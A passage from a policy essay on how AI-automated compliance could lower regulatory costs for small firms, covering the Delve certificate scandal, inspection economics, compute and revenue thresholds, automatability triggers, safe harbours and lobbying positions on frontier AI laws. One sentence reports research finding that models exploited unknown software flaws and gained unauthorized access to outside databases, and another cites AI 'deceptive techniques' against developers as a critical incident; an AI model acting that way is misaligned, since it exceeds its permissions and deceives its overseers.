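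When ComplianceHub.wiki wrote about the case in April 2026, no court had found any defendant liable. No regulator or prosecutor appears to have announced charges against Delve. The plaintiffs have to connect the certificates to the breach, which may be difficult because the hackers used stolen login details, and a company with an honest SOC 2 report can still lose those.

### What distrust costs small firms

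If buyers stop trusting cheap certificates, they can ask for more proof or choose a supplier they already know. Suppose the small firm from the worked example uses the cheap tool, which cuts its yearly compliance cost from $400,000 to $120,000. Its 50 customers then each send their own security and bias questions, and each set takes 20 hours to answer at $60 an hour. That adds $60,000 a year and raises the firm's burden from 2.4% of revenue to 3.6%. If customers trust the large firm without asking, the ratio between the two burdens rises from 100 to 1 to 150 to 1. (These figures are invented.)

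Some of this happened after Delve. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, reports that companies which check their suppliers' security began requiring independent verification of Delve's reports. Chio runs a business that sells software for such checks, so he has an interest in demand for them. According to Inc., the start-ups Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x said they were moving to rival platforms. LiteLLM left for Vanta and planned to get certified again.

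A low price has become a warning sign. ComplianceHub.wiki advises buyers to scrutinise any supplier that obtained three certificates together for under $15,000 in under 60 days. A small firm that used a very good tool to comply honestly could fall into that group, and would then have to pay to prove that its certificates were real.

However, these customers moved to other automated platforms, so they seem to have lost faith in one vendor more than in automation. Nobody appears to have measured whether buyers have since turned away small suppliers or the price of a SOC 2 report has risen. Delve's customers faced extra checking and repeated audits, but there is no evidence yet of lasting harm to other small firms. The GDPR record is a stronger reason to expect such harm, since websites dropped small vendors within days when they feared fines.

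### Four checks and who pays for them

A regulator can keep cheap evidence honest by checking some of it. The most basic check is sampling, in which inspectors pick firms at random and compare their files with their products. Skipping the real work stops paying when:

q × L > S

Here S is the substantive cost a firm avoids by cheating, q is the chance that an inspector catches it, and L is what it then loses. Suppose S is $100,000 for the firm with revenue of $5 million. The EU's AI Act caps a small firm's fine for breaking the high-risk duties at 3% of revenue, or $150,000 here, so q would have to exceed 67% to deter cheating. If the regulator could also take the product off the market, costing the firm another $1 million, the threshold would fall to about 9%.

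That makes a large difference to the regulator's budget. Suppose 5,000 firms are covered, and each inspection takes 80 hours at $100 an hour and always detects any violation. Inspecting 9% of the firms each year would take about 20 inspectors and cost $3.6 million, while inspecting 67% would take about 150 inspectors and cost $26.8 million.

Inspectors can also rerun a firm's tests. For hiring software, they could submit 1,000 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age and compare the scores. If the test costs $200,000 to design and 400 products are on the market, the design cost is $500 per product. The regulator pays once for work that each firm would otherwise pay for separately, which helps small firms most. The regulator has to keep the test applications secret and change them often, or firms will train their software to pass. Rerunning tests can't show whether a customer's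 staff really review the software's decisions.

Lawmakers can make the tool's vendor liable for false evidence. The vendor would buy insurance and add the premium to its price. If each customer had a 1% chance a year of a $500,000 loss from a bad certificate, the premium would be at least $5,000, nearly as much as the $6,000 that DeepDelver's company paid for everything. Without compulsory insurance, liability may do little to protect customers, because a young vendor can run out of money. Delve had raised about $35 million, or roughly $21,000 for each of its 1,700 customers. The firm that uses the tool should stay liable as well, or it will have no reason to ask how the tool got its evidence.

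Keeping the auditor independent of the tool would have addressed the central allegation against Delve. IANS recommends asking a platform vendor what the auditor can see and when, and getting written confirmation that the auditor designed its own tests. These questions are easy to ask, but the buyer has to trust the answers. Duflo and colleagues tested stronger safeguards in Gujarat. For some plants, auditors were assigned at random, received a fixed fee from a central pool, and knew that others would re-measure some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

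| Check | Main cost | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|
| Random inspections | Inspectors' time | The regulator, though inspected firms lose staff time |
| Rerunning tests | Designing and updating the tests | The regulator, while firms provide access |
| Vendor liability | Insurance | The vendor, then its customers through the price |
| Independent auditors | A separate audit fee and the loss of package discounts | The firm, or all firms through a shared fund |

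Random inspections and rerun tests suit small firms better than separate audits, because the regulator bears most of the cost. An audit fee is a fixed compliance cost that could use up much of what a firm saved by using the AI tool.

### The regulator needs automation too

When firms can produce a 200-page file in an afternoon, regulators will receive more and longer files. Unless they automate too, they may fall behind, as German supervisors did with banks' risk models.

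AI can read every file and flag those that contradict themselves, such as a test report dated before the model existed. It can also compare files from different firms. A buyer who received a single Delve report could not know that hundreds of others used the same words, whereas a regulator holding all 494 could compare all 121,771 pairs almost immediately. But a dishonest vendor could defeat this check by having a language model reword each report.

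Inspectors should therefore keep choosing some firms at random, since a firm that learns what the software flags can write its file to avoid being flagged. They should also test their software on files with known faults, because it will make mistakes, and it may miss the same faults as the vendor's tool if both use the same model.

If the 5,000 firms split the $3.6 million inspection budget equally, each would pay $720 a year. For the firm with $5 million in revenue, that is 0.014% of revenue and far less than a second audit would cost.

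## Write the rule so that the savings reach small firms

Random inspections help keep cheap compliance evidence reliable, but a small firm's costs depend more on how lawmakers write the rule. They can exempt small firms, delay the law until compliance tools are cheap, reward firms that use approved tools, pay for the tools, or publish the rule in a form that software can read. The table compares these options for the small firm in the worked example, which has revenue of $5 million and would spend $400,000 a year on manual compliance.

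| Option | Small firm's cost | Safety | Large firms' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Nothing until the firm outgrows the threshold, then the full cost | Exempt firms can still cause harm | Shrinks for firms below the threshold |
| Automatability trigger | Nothing until the law starts, then about $120,000 a year with a cheap tool | No protection until the law starts | Shrinks if every firm can buy the tool at the same price |
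| Safe harbour for approved tools | Less spent on proving compliance | Depends on whether the tool catches cheats | Grows if only a few vendors win approval |
| Free public tools | Set-up and staff time | Good while the tool is accurate and current | Shrinks |
| Vouchers | Falls by the value of the voucher, if vendors compete | Little direct effect | Shrinks, unless vendors raise their prices |
| Machine-readable rules | Less spent on finding out what applies | Fewer accidental violations, but mistakes in the code spread to every user | Shrinks as new vendors enter |

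### Size thresholds in current laws

Laws on the most capable AI models mostly rely on size thresholds. They usually start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

| Law | Training compute | Revenue | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) | No test | August 2025 |
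| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 | More than $500 million a year for the strictest duties | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same as California | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | January 2027 |

The EU threshold is only a presumption, which a developer can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The three state laws are nearly identical, though Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of the largest developers from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three states chose mandatory transparency, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

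The revenue test answers most of the small-firm objection to these state laws. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) estimates that only a few companies meet both tests today. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, argues that the rules still affect start-ups that build on the largest models. They do, though indirectly, and a lower threshold would make the effect worse.

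Training cost is the third possible measure. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. New York's law originally had a $100 million cost test too, but amendments in March 2026 replaced it with California's wording, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

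### How thresholds age

President Biden's October 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which no model on the market had crossed at the time. Grok 3 crossed it in February 2025. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

As computing gets cheaper, firms with less money can afford training runs that cross a compute threshold. O'Keefe and Frazier put the cost of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the same training run would cost about $50 million in 2026 and $25 million in 2028. A threshold set at $100 million in training cost avoids this problem because it doesn't fall as computing gets cheaper.

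Training also gets more efficient, so capable models can fall below a fixed computing threshold. If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability halved each year, then in three years developers could match a model trained today with 10^26 operations using only 1.25 × 10^25. The EU's law would cover that model, but the state laws would not. A cost test makes this problem worse, since a developer could buy more computing each year without reaching $100 million.

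*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that recent developments have undermined an assumption behind nearly every major AI regulation, that capability comes mainly from ever larger initial training runs. Newer "reasoning" models get some of their ability from the computing they use to answer each question, and a training threshold doesn't count that. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes requiring developers to get a regulator's approval for the largest models, also warns that a compute threshold may cover safe models.

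Lawmakers can plan for a threshold going out of date by giving someone the power to change it. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold, but California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, every year from 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Its recommendations should keep the strictest duties aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers", according to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The legislature still has to act on them, and by then a threshold that needs frequent changes may be out of date again.

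The Center for Data Innovation would replace the compute threshold with a definition based on dangerous capabilities. That fits the purpose of the laws better, but it adds a cost for small developers, because a firm can look up its compute use in its own records, whereas it has to test a model to learn what the model can do. A developer that wants to rebut the EU's presumption also has to test its model. As with Basel's internal models, that option is worth most to firms that can afford the tests.

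### How firms stay below a threshold

A threshold also gives firms a reason to stay just under it. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* compares this to the rule that American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, which leads some customers to split a large sum into smaller ones. An AI developer could likewise find ways to count its compute that keep it under the threshold.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, is an easy way to do this. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a large model, 3 × 10^25 to generate text with it and 1 × 10^25 to train a smaller model on that text. Each step is below 10^26, but the total is 1.2 × 10^26. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a developer uses to produce the final system, which would close this loophole. New York's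 law once covered distilled models explicitly, but the March 2026 amendments dropped that wording too.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI developers already do this. If they do, they should report many models just below 10^26 operations and few just above.

Revenue is harder to manipulate, partly because the state laws add in the revenue of a developer's affiliates. A revenue threshold also gives a fast-growing firm little reason to stay below it. Suppose the strictest duties cost $5 million a year and a developer with a 10% margin has revenue of $499 million. Once it crosses the threshold, it needs about $549 million to get back to its old profit. If its revenue doubles every year, that takes about seven weeks. If AI cuts the cost of the duties to $1.5 million, the developer needs only $514 million.

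A revenue test would exempt a developer with billions in investment and hardly any sales from the strictest duties, even though its models could be as dangerous as a large company's. In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead of regulating individual models. For that purpose, a company's total spending on AI research and computing would be a better threshold than revenue, because a laboratory can't build a frontier model on a small research budget.

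### What the EU's digital omnibus gives small firms

The EU's duties for high-risk systems have no size threshold. Rather than add one, European lawmakers eased and delayed the duties through the digital omnibus on AI, a package of amendments they adopted in 2026.

The most valuable change is the delay from August 2026 to December 2027, and every firm gets it. If the rule costs every firm $400,000 a year regardless of size, the sixteen-month delay saves about $530,000 for a small firm and the same for a firm a hundred times as large. Small and large firms got relief together, as they did in American banking in 2018.

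The omnibus also lets small firms run a simpler quality management system. The original Act already let them use a simplified form for technical documentation, and the omnibus extends that option to "small mid-caps", companies too large to meet the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized firm but with fewer than 750 employees. This sensibly softens the jump in requirements at 250 employees, though it creates another at 750.

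Automation reduces the savings from the simplified form. In the worked example, the small firm spends $200,000 of its $400,000 on documents and records. If the form halves that, a firm that works by hand saves $100,000 a year. If AI has already cut the $200,000 by nine tenths, only $20,000 is left and the form saves $10,000. Customers also don't have to accept the form. If large employers keep asking their small suppliers for the full file, the relief has failed, and a survey of those suppliers would show it.

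### How an automatability trigger works

A size threshold determines who has to comply with a rule, and an automatability trigger determines when. O'Keefe and Frazier illustrate the trigger with an imaginary law that fines anyone who exports certain AI models' weights without permission. The law would cover models trained with more than $10 million of computing that could help a person without advanced training engineer a dangerous pathogen. To meet the second condition, a model would have to raise that person's chance of success by 50%, or halve the cost, compared with having only the internet.

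Specialists test for this ability largely by hand at present, which a large company can afford and a small one may not. The trigger would therefore hold the law back until a cheap automated test exists:

1. Somebody develops a system that can determine whether the law covers a given model.
2. The Secretary of Commerce finds that the system wrongly flags at most 1% of the models that the law does not cover, and misses at most 1% of those it does.
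3. The Secretary also finds that all the regulated firms can get the system on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation, and that it gives a clear summary for people to review.
4. One month after the Secretary announces this finding, the law takes effect.

All the numbers are placeholders. For a developer that spent $10 million on computing, a $10,000 test adds 0.1% to that cost. A compute or revenue threshold limits compliance costs to rich firms, whereas a trigger is meant to make compliance cheap for every firm. With a trigger, toolmakers would also know in advance that a market is coming.

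But the $10,000 covers only the test. A developer whose model fails can't export the weights without permission, and automation doesn't make up for the lost sales.

### Can anyone show that the tool is accurate?

The 1% error rate is hard to establish. To be 95% confident that a tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, an official would have to see it catch 299 different dangerous models in a row, and there may not be that many for years. Officials could test the tool on many altered versions of a few models, but a tool that catches one version will probably catch the others, so the extra tests would add little evidence.

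A perfect tool could therefore fail to trigger the law for lack of evidence. If the law permitted a miss rate of 10%, the official would need only 29 catches in a row. Lawmakers would have to accept this weaker proof, and they should set the permitted miss rate knowing how many models are available to test.

O'Keefe and Frazier point out that a malicious developer could use the score from a widely available test as a training signal to build the kind of model the law is meant to contain. Limiting the test to approved users would reduce that risk, but it would conflict with the condition that every regulated firm can get it.

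### Who decides, and who gains from delay

The sample clause leaves the finding to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion" and sets no deadline. In *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?* (2026), a shorter version of their argument, O'Keefe and Frazier accept that an administration opposed to regulation could delay the finding well beyond what the legislature intended.

Developers that the law would cover also gain from delay. One of them may own the best tool, since large developers know the most about testing models. That developer could keep the law from taking effect by charging $10,001 for the tool or by not selling it.

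A deadline for the official would help. Chaudhri and colleagues describe "shot clocks", which force a default decision, a referral upwards or a review if an agency does nothing for a set time. The default matters a great deal. Under the American drug law of 1938, the Food and Drug Administration had only 60 days to stop an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, as *Certified Safe* recounts. With an automatability trigger, the law should take effect if the official misses the deadline, because the official can always prevent that by publishing a reason.

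### What if the danger arrives before the tool?

O'Keefe and Frazier argue that an AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also too weak to be very dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. They concede that some risks may appear before AI can automate compliance. The argument is plausible for paperwork, since a model that can't fill in a form is unlikely to be able to design a weapon. It is weaker for the sample clause, which requires a very accurate test, because a model may be able to do something harmful long before anyone can cheaply and reliably measure that ability.

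According to Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Their paper, *Trust but Verify*, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may lock in ineffective policies and acting late may leave people exposed to serious harm. Using a trigger means choosing to wait, despite the risk of acting late.

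Waiting is reasonable when it saves firms more than it adds in expected accident losses. As a rough example, suppose a law would cover 100 small firms that would each spend $400,000 a year complying by hand. Waiting saves them $40 million a year. If the law would cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident by more than 4 percentage points, waiting costs more than it saves. For a $100 billion accident, the threshold is 0.04 points. A trigger therefore suits rules against frequent, modest, reversible harms, but it suits the sample law badly, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public.

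### Could one dominant vendor satisfy the clause?

The sample clause requires only that "an automated system" exist, so one vendor is enough to satisfy it. The finding is also made only once. If the vendor charged $10,000 for the test on the day of the finding and $50,000 a year later, the law would stay in force and small firms would have to pay the higher price. Suspending the law whenever the price rose would be worse, because the vendor could then suspend it at will.

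The price cap also applies per evaluation, so a small developer that tests 30 versions of its model in a year would pay $300,000, about as much as the expensive tool costs in the worked example.

A better trigger would therefore have these features:

- The law starts one month after the finding or on a fixed date, whichever comes first.
- Anyone may submit a tool, and the official has 90 days to publish a decision with reasons.
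- At least two independent vendors sell a qualifying tool, or the government offers one.
- The cap applies to a firm's total cost in a year, and vendors commit to their prices for several years.

The fixed date limits the damage if the other conditions can't be met. But it removes the guarantee of low cost, because the law will start on that date even if the tools are still expensive. A lawmaker who can't accept a fixed date should ask whether the rule is worth having.

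### Safe harbours for approved tools

Once officials can identify a good compliance tool, the law could reward firms for using it. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that these firms could face fewer inspections, or courts could presume they complied unless the regulator shows otherwise. A stronger version would treat proper use of the tool as conclusive proof of reasonable care, which would block negligence lawsuits.

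Some AI laws already contain safe harbours, though not for compliance tools. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply. The three state laws let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal standard instead of the state's own. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois accepts a federal standard only if it also requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. This condition stops the safe harbour from weakening Illinois's requirements.

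A different Illinois bill offers a generous safe harbour. As introduced, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. AI can write both documents in an afternoon, and the developer would be protected whether or not the protocol was any good.

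A well-designed safe harbour helps small firms most where the rule is vague, because it specifies what the regulator will accept. It could also spare them most of their customers' questions, which cost the small firm $60,000 a year in the earlier example, if customers could rely on the approved tool's report without risking a fine. The protection would have to cover the customer as well as the supplier, since customers ask these questions because they fear a fine.

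The safe harbour could protect cheats. In the earlier inspection example, inspectors had to catch about 9% of cheats to make cheating unprofitable. If firms with an approved tool face half as many inspections, only about 4.5% get caught and cheating becomes profitable again, unless the tool exposes about one in 23 of the remaining cheats. A vendor paid by its customers has little reason to report those who cheat, so the law could require the tool to send failed tests straight to the regulator.

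O'Keefe and Frazier would also deny protection to firms that mislead the tool or feed it incomplete information. Regulators can check whether the safe harbour works by inspecting random samples of firms with and without it. If the protected firms break the rule as often as the others, regulators should withdraw the approval.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that any private company that certifies AI developers should need government approval, and the Delve affair is a good reason to require it. But a slow approval process can protect approved vendors by keeping new ones out. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest starting an approval scheme only when several vendors qualify. After that, the warning signs are a shrinking list of approved vendors, long waits for new ones, and prices that rise after approval.

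### Free tools and vouchers

The government can also pay for the tools. It can build a free one, or give small firms vouchers to spend with private vendors.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a rule covers 5,000 small firms. A public tool that costs $10 million to build and $4 million a year to maintain would cost $30 million over five years, or $1,200 per firm per year. Giving each firm a $20,000 voucher every year would cost $500 million over the same period. The public tool is far cheaper because the government pays for development once.

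Vouchers let each firm choose a tool that suits it, which matters when firms are very different. But they work only where vendors compete. In the worked example, the costly tool saves the small firm $300,000 a year and the vendor charges $280,000. If the firm gets a $50,000 voucher, the vendor can raise the price to $330,000 and take the whole subsidy, leaving the firm with the same $20,000 gain as before. The government can detect this by comparing vendors' prices before and after the scheme starts, and their prices for customers with and without vouchers.

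Small firms may also ignore the scheme. Britain's Help to Grow: Digital offered them up to £5,000 off approved software from early 2022, but it closed a year later because so few had used it. Founders who are too busy to read the rule may not apply for a voucher either.

Public tools fail less visibly. They usually fall behind the law because the money goes to building them and not to updating them. An easy check is to compare the date of a tool's last update with the date of the latest official guidance. A mistake in a public tool also affects every firm that relies on it, so regulators shouldn't use the same tool to choose whom to inspect.

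Some tests need a lot of computing power, so free software isn't always enough. SB 53 provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. According to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a consortium must deliver a plan for the cluster by 1 January 2027, but those provisions apply only if the legislature appropriates the money. An estimate of small firms' costs shouldn't count this conditional promise of public computing as a saving.

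O'Keefe and Frazier list other ways to speed up the development of compliance tools, such as assembling datasets for toolmakers and paying for their computing. They also mention advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product if somebody makes it. The government could promise to buy 2,000 model evaluations at $10,000 each from vendors that pass an accuracy test, then give the evaluations to small developers. It would spend at most $20 million, and nothing if no tool passed. This would complement an automatability trigger because it would pay vendors to bring the trigger date forward, while the regulated firms would prefer to delay it.

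### Publish the rule in a form that software can read

Each compliance vendor now has to turn the law into software for itself. An agency could do this once and publish the result. The deadlines for reporting a serious AI incident, which KPMG sets out for the three states, would be easy to write as instructions for a computer:

- If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, notify the public safety authorities within 24 hours.
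- In California, report a critical incident to the state within 15 days.
- In New York and Illinois, report it within 72 hours.

With such a file, a two-person vendor could offer a reliable deadline checker in a day, and every vendor could update at once when a state changed its deadline. The idea dates back to at least the 1980s, when Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London wrote parts of the British Nationality Act as a computer program. But Chaudhri and colleagues report that there are still few public collections of reusable compliance rules. They recommend that agencies start with high-impact rules and that each agency maintain its own.

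Publishing rules this way could also protect small firms' secrets. Chaudhri and colleagues describe zero-knowledge proofs, cryptographic methods that let a firm prove it has met a precise requirement without revealing the underlying data. The ten-person firm could then prove to a customer or a rival's tool that its software had passed a test without revealing how the software works.

The method doesn't work where the law requires judgment. Software can count 72 hours, but it can't determine whether a risk was "foreseeable and material", or whether an AI system used "deceptive techniques" against its developer, which is one of the things that make an incident critical. Firms would still need advice on those questions.

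The published code can also be wrong. Chaudhri and colleagues rightly want the legal text to remain authoritative, but this means a small firm could follow the government's own file and still break the law. The agency should therefore promise not to penalize firms for following an error in the file before the agency corrected it, and should publish every correction. A long list of corrections would show that the rule was too vague to encode. Writing the code before passing the law would catch some mistakes in the law. The US Supreme Court once considered a gambling statute that referred to tax reporting but cited a chapter of the tax code about something else. A program that followed the reference would have failed immediately.

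O'Keefe and Frazier go further and suggest favouring policies that are easy to automate. That would lower small firms' costs, but it could also fill the law with duties that are cheap only because they are paperwork. A rule that requires a 200-page file is easy to automate and may prevent no harm. Lawmakers should look for duties that software can perform and that also measure the harm. For hiring software, a good example is the test that submits pairs of applications differing only in the applicant's age.

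## Work out who would change their position

Suppose the earlier steps show that AI would cut a small firm's cost of complying with a proposed rule from $400,000 a year to $120,000. The last step is to ask whose vote or lobbying that would change. One way to find out is to remove every sentence about compliance cost from what each group has published and check whether the rest still supports the same conclusion. If it does, cheaper compliance probably won't change that group's position.

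| Group | Main position in 2025 and 2026 | How much rests on compliance cost | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups and their investors | Regulate the use of AI, not its development, and spare start-ups | A lot for small founders, less for investors | Opposition to any rule on development, fear of delay |
| Frontier labs | Most want federal rules for the largest developers | Almost none | Liability, trade secrets, delay, the power to block a model |
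| Large firms that use AI | Postpone and simplify the rules | A lot | Fines, liability, unclear standards |
| Compliance vendors | The right software makes the rules manageable | Their income depends on it | Opposition to free tools and simpler rules |
| Safety advocates | Binding rules, and for some a pause | None | The whole case, plus a new reason to cover smaller firms |
| Legislators | Divided | Some | China, state powers, distrust of AI companies |

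### The strictest frontier rules already exempt small firms

The small-firm objection is strongest against rules with no size threshold, such as the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The ten-person firm with the hiring software has to meet those duties, so a cheap compliance tool would help it a lot.

California and New York require only the largest frontier AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). A ten-person firm spends nothing on these duties, so a tool that automates 90% of the work would save it no money.

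In June, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed a similar limit for a federal law (Anthropic 2026). Its framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A firm with $5 million in revenue would have to grow a hundredfold to meet the revenue test.

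A frontier rule can still raise small firms' costs indirectly, as the start-up group Engine argues, because many of them build on the large developers' models. But the amount looks small. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer with $500 million in revenue spends $5 million a year on the strictest duties and recovers all of it by raising its prices 1%. A start-up that buys $500,000 of access to its models would pay $5,000 more. If AI cut the cost of the duties to $1.5 million, the increase would be $1,500. A long delay to a model the start-up needs could hurt it much more, and compliance software wouldn't shorten a delay that the law requires.

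So when somebody uses the small-firm objection against a frontier rule, it is worth asking which small firms they have in mind.

### Start-ups and their investors

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) calls start-ups "Little Tech" and campaigns on their behalf. *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), the firm's fullest statement on exemptions, says that Little Tech "will struggle to wade through complex compliance regimes" and will have to divert money and people from its products. *Regulate AI use not AI development*, also from a16z, says that larger companies may be able to assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to the same work. Cheap automated compliance would answer much of this objection.

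Appenzeller and Perault also explain why size thresholds often miss their target. Developers build on one another's models, so it is hard to say what a given model cost. They cite a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Meta's freely available Llama model on examples of step-by-step reasoning. The final training run probably cost less than $1,000. Producing the examples very likely cost millions, and all the research behind both companies' models cost something like $1 billion. A $100 million threshold would exempt this model or cover it, depending on which of these costs the regulator counts.

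They therefore prefer a revenue threshold, and the state frontier laws passed since then include one. But they have a very high threshold in mind. They say $100 billion, the figure in a Texas proposal, would probably still separate Little Tech from the larger companies. That threshold would have exempted both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

Another post, a16z's *What counts as an AI startup*, objects that some fast-growing start-ups could face the same compliance burdens as the largest technology companies. But such start-ups can have a lot of money. In 2025, a16z led a $2 billion investment in Thinking Machines Lab before the company had released a product. If a company like that spent $1 billion a year on research, the $5 million of duties would add 0.5% to its costs, even without any automation. Paperwork should matter little to its investors, who have good reason to worry instead that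 a regulator could hold back its only important model.

a16z's deeper objection, stated under the heading "Regulate harmful use, not size", is that restricting how companies build models would slow American developers while powerful open models stayed available abroad. That argument would be just as strong if compliance were free. Whether a16z is right depends on the harm. Regulating use works well against a biased hiring decision, because a regulator can find the employer and correct the decision, but it works badly if a downloaded model helps somebody make a weapon, because the punishment comes too late.

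Cheap compliance would do more to weaken a16z's complaint about differing state laws. a16z's *Inside Little Tech* says the cumulative weight of such obligations falls hardest on small teams, and AI is good at comparing the deadlines and forms of many states. Cheap compliance might even matter in court. American judges sometimes have to weigh the burden that a state law puts on out-of-state businesses against its benefits, and Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) complain in *The Evidence Gap* that judges almost never have the data to do this properly. The prices of compliance tools would supply some of that data, and a state could use them to defend its law.

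The people most likely to change their minds are therefore founders of ordinary small companies that a rule covers. If the founder of the ten-person firm opposed the AI Act because of a $400,000 bill, a reliable quote for $120,000 is a reason to reconsider. It would not address the concerns of a venture fund that mainly objects to regulating development.

### Frontier labs

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on AI within hours of one another. OpenAI's founders wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a call for a global pact to keep humans in control.

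The most specific proposal came from Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), whose *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a law with risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and a slower pace for the most advanced models. Earlier that year, he had argued that regulators should treat frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft.

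The cost of compliance hardly matters to these companies. Delay matters far more. Amodei's plan includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab may use a new model to develop the next one. If a 75-day wait postponed a model that would bring in $2 billion a year, the lab would lose about $410 million, roughly 80 times the $5 million it spends on the other duties. (The revenue is invented.)

The labs are also bargaining over secrets, liability and the power to block models, and automation would not settle any of these questions. Anthropic's framework would let developers remove trade secrets from their public reports and would bind outside evaluators to confidentiality. It offers several options for blocking models, including one that would require the government to go to court.

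The labs also have their own reason to want a law, since a lab could reasonably prefer strict rules to unpredictable restrictions. Ramzanali and Lenhart recount that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and that the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next model. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks. LawAI, a research institute, wants legislation to replace such improvised powers, which give a company no due process.

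But large companies disagree with each other. Hassabis proposed a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American broker-dealers, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has answered Anthropic's proposals with at least three different arguments:

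- In September 2026 Sacks accused the labs of trying to form a cartel and said that METR, an evaluation group Amodei had recommended, was not independent of Anthropic's investors and staff. Erick Erickson quotes the remarks in The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026).
- In October, Sacks said a draft bill from Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).
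- At the end of November the argument was about cost. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," VandeHei and Allen quote Sacks as writing, but the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Cheaper compliance weakens only the November argument. That argument also has a gap, because a company that adapts an open model for its own use would fall far below the limits in Anthropic's framework. The argument would become strong if lawmakers later extended the rules to small models, which safety advocates have long considered risky.

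The October argument is partly right. The framework allows for yearly reviews of who is covered and suggests that a test of model capabilities may eventually replace the computing threshold. Most of Silicon Valley would stay exempt as long as the revenue and spending test remained, but small developers could be covered if lawmakers dropped that test too.

Erickson makes a better case than Sacks about liability. Audits are a fixed cost, but liability grows with what a product does, so a large lab might welcome audits and avoid liability. Amodei's September essay did not mention product liability, and Erickson took the omission as evidence of this. But Anthropic's June framework had already ruled out a safe harbour for companies that follow the federal rules. In November Amodei wrote that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability", which Mowshowitz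 (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

The leaked bill is a better test because Anthropic wrote it for lawmakers, not the public. If the company wanted to raise its rivals' costs, as in Salop and Scheffman's theory, the bill should put heavy duties on smaller developers. If it wanted a light rule for itself, the bill should limit what the regulator can do.

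Anthropic's draft AI bill fits a light rule better than a strict one. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, 2026). Evaluators would not need a licence (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than a bipartisan bill already in Congress and thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its safety concerns.

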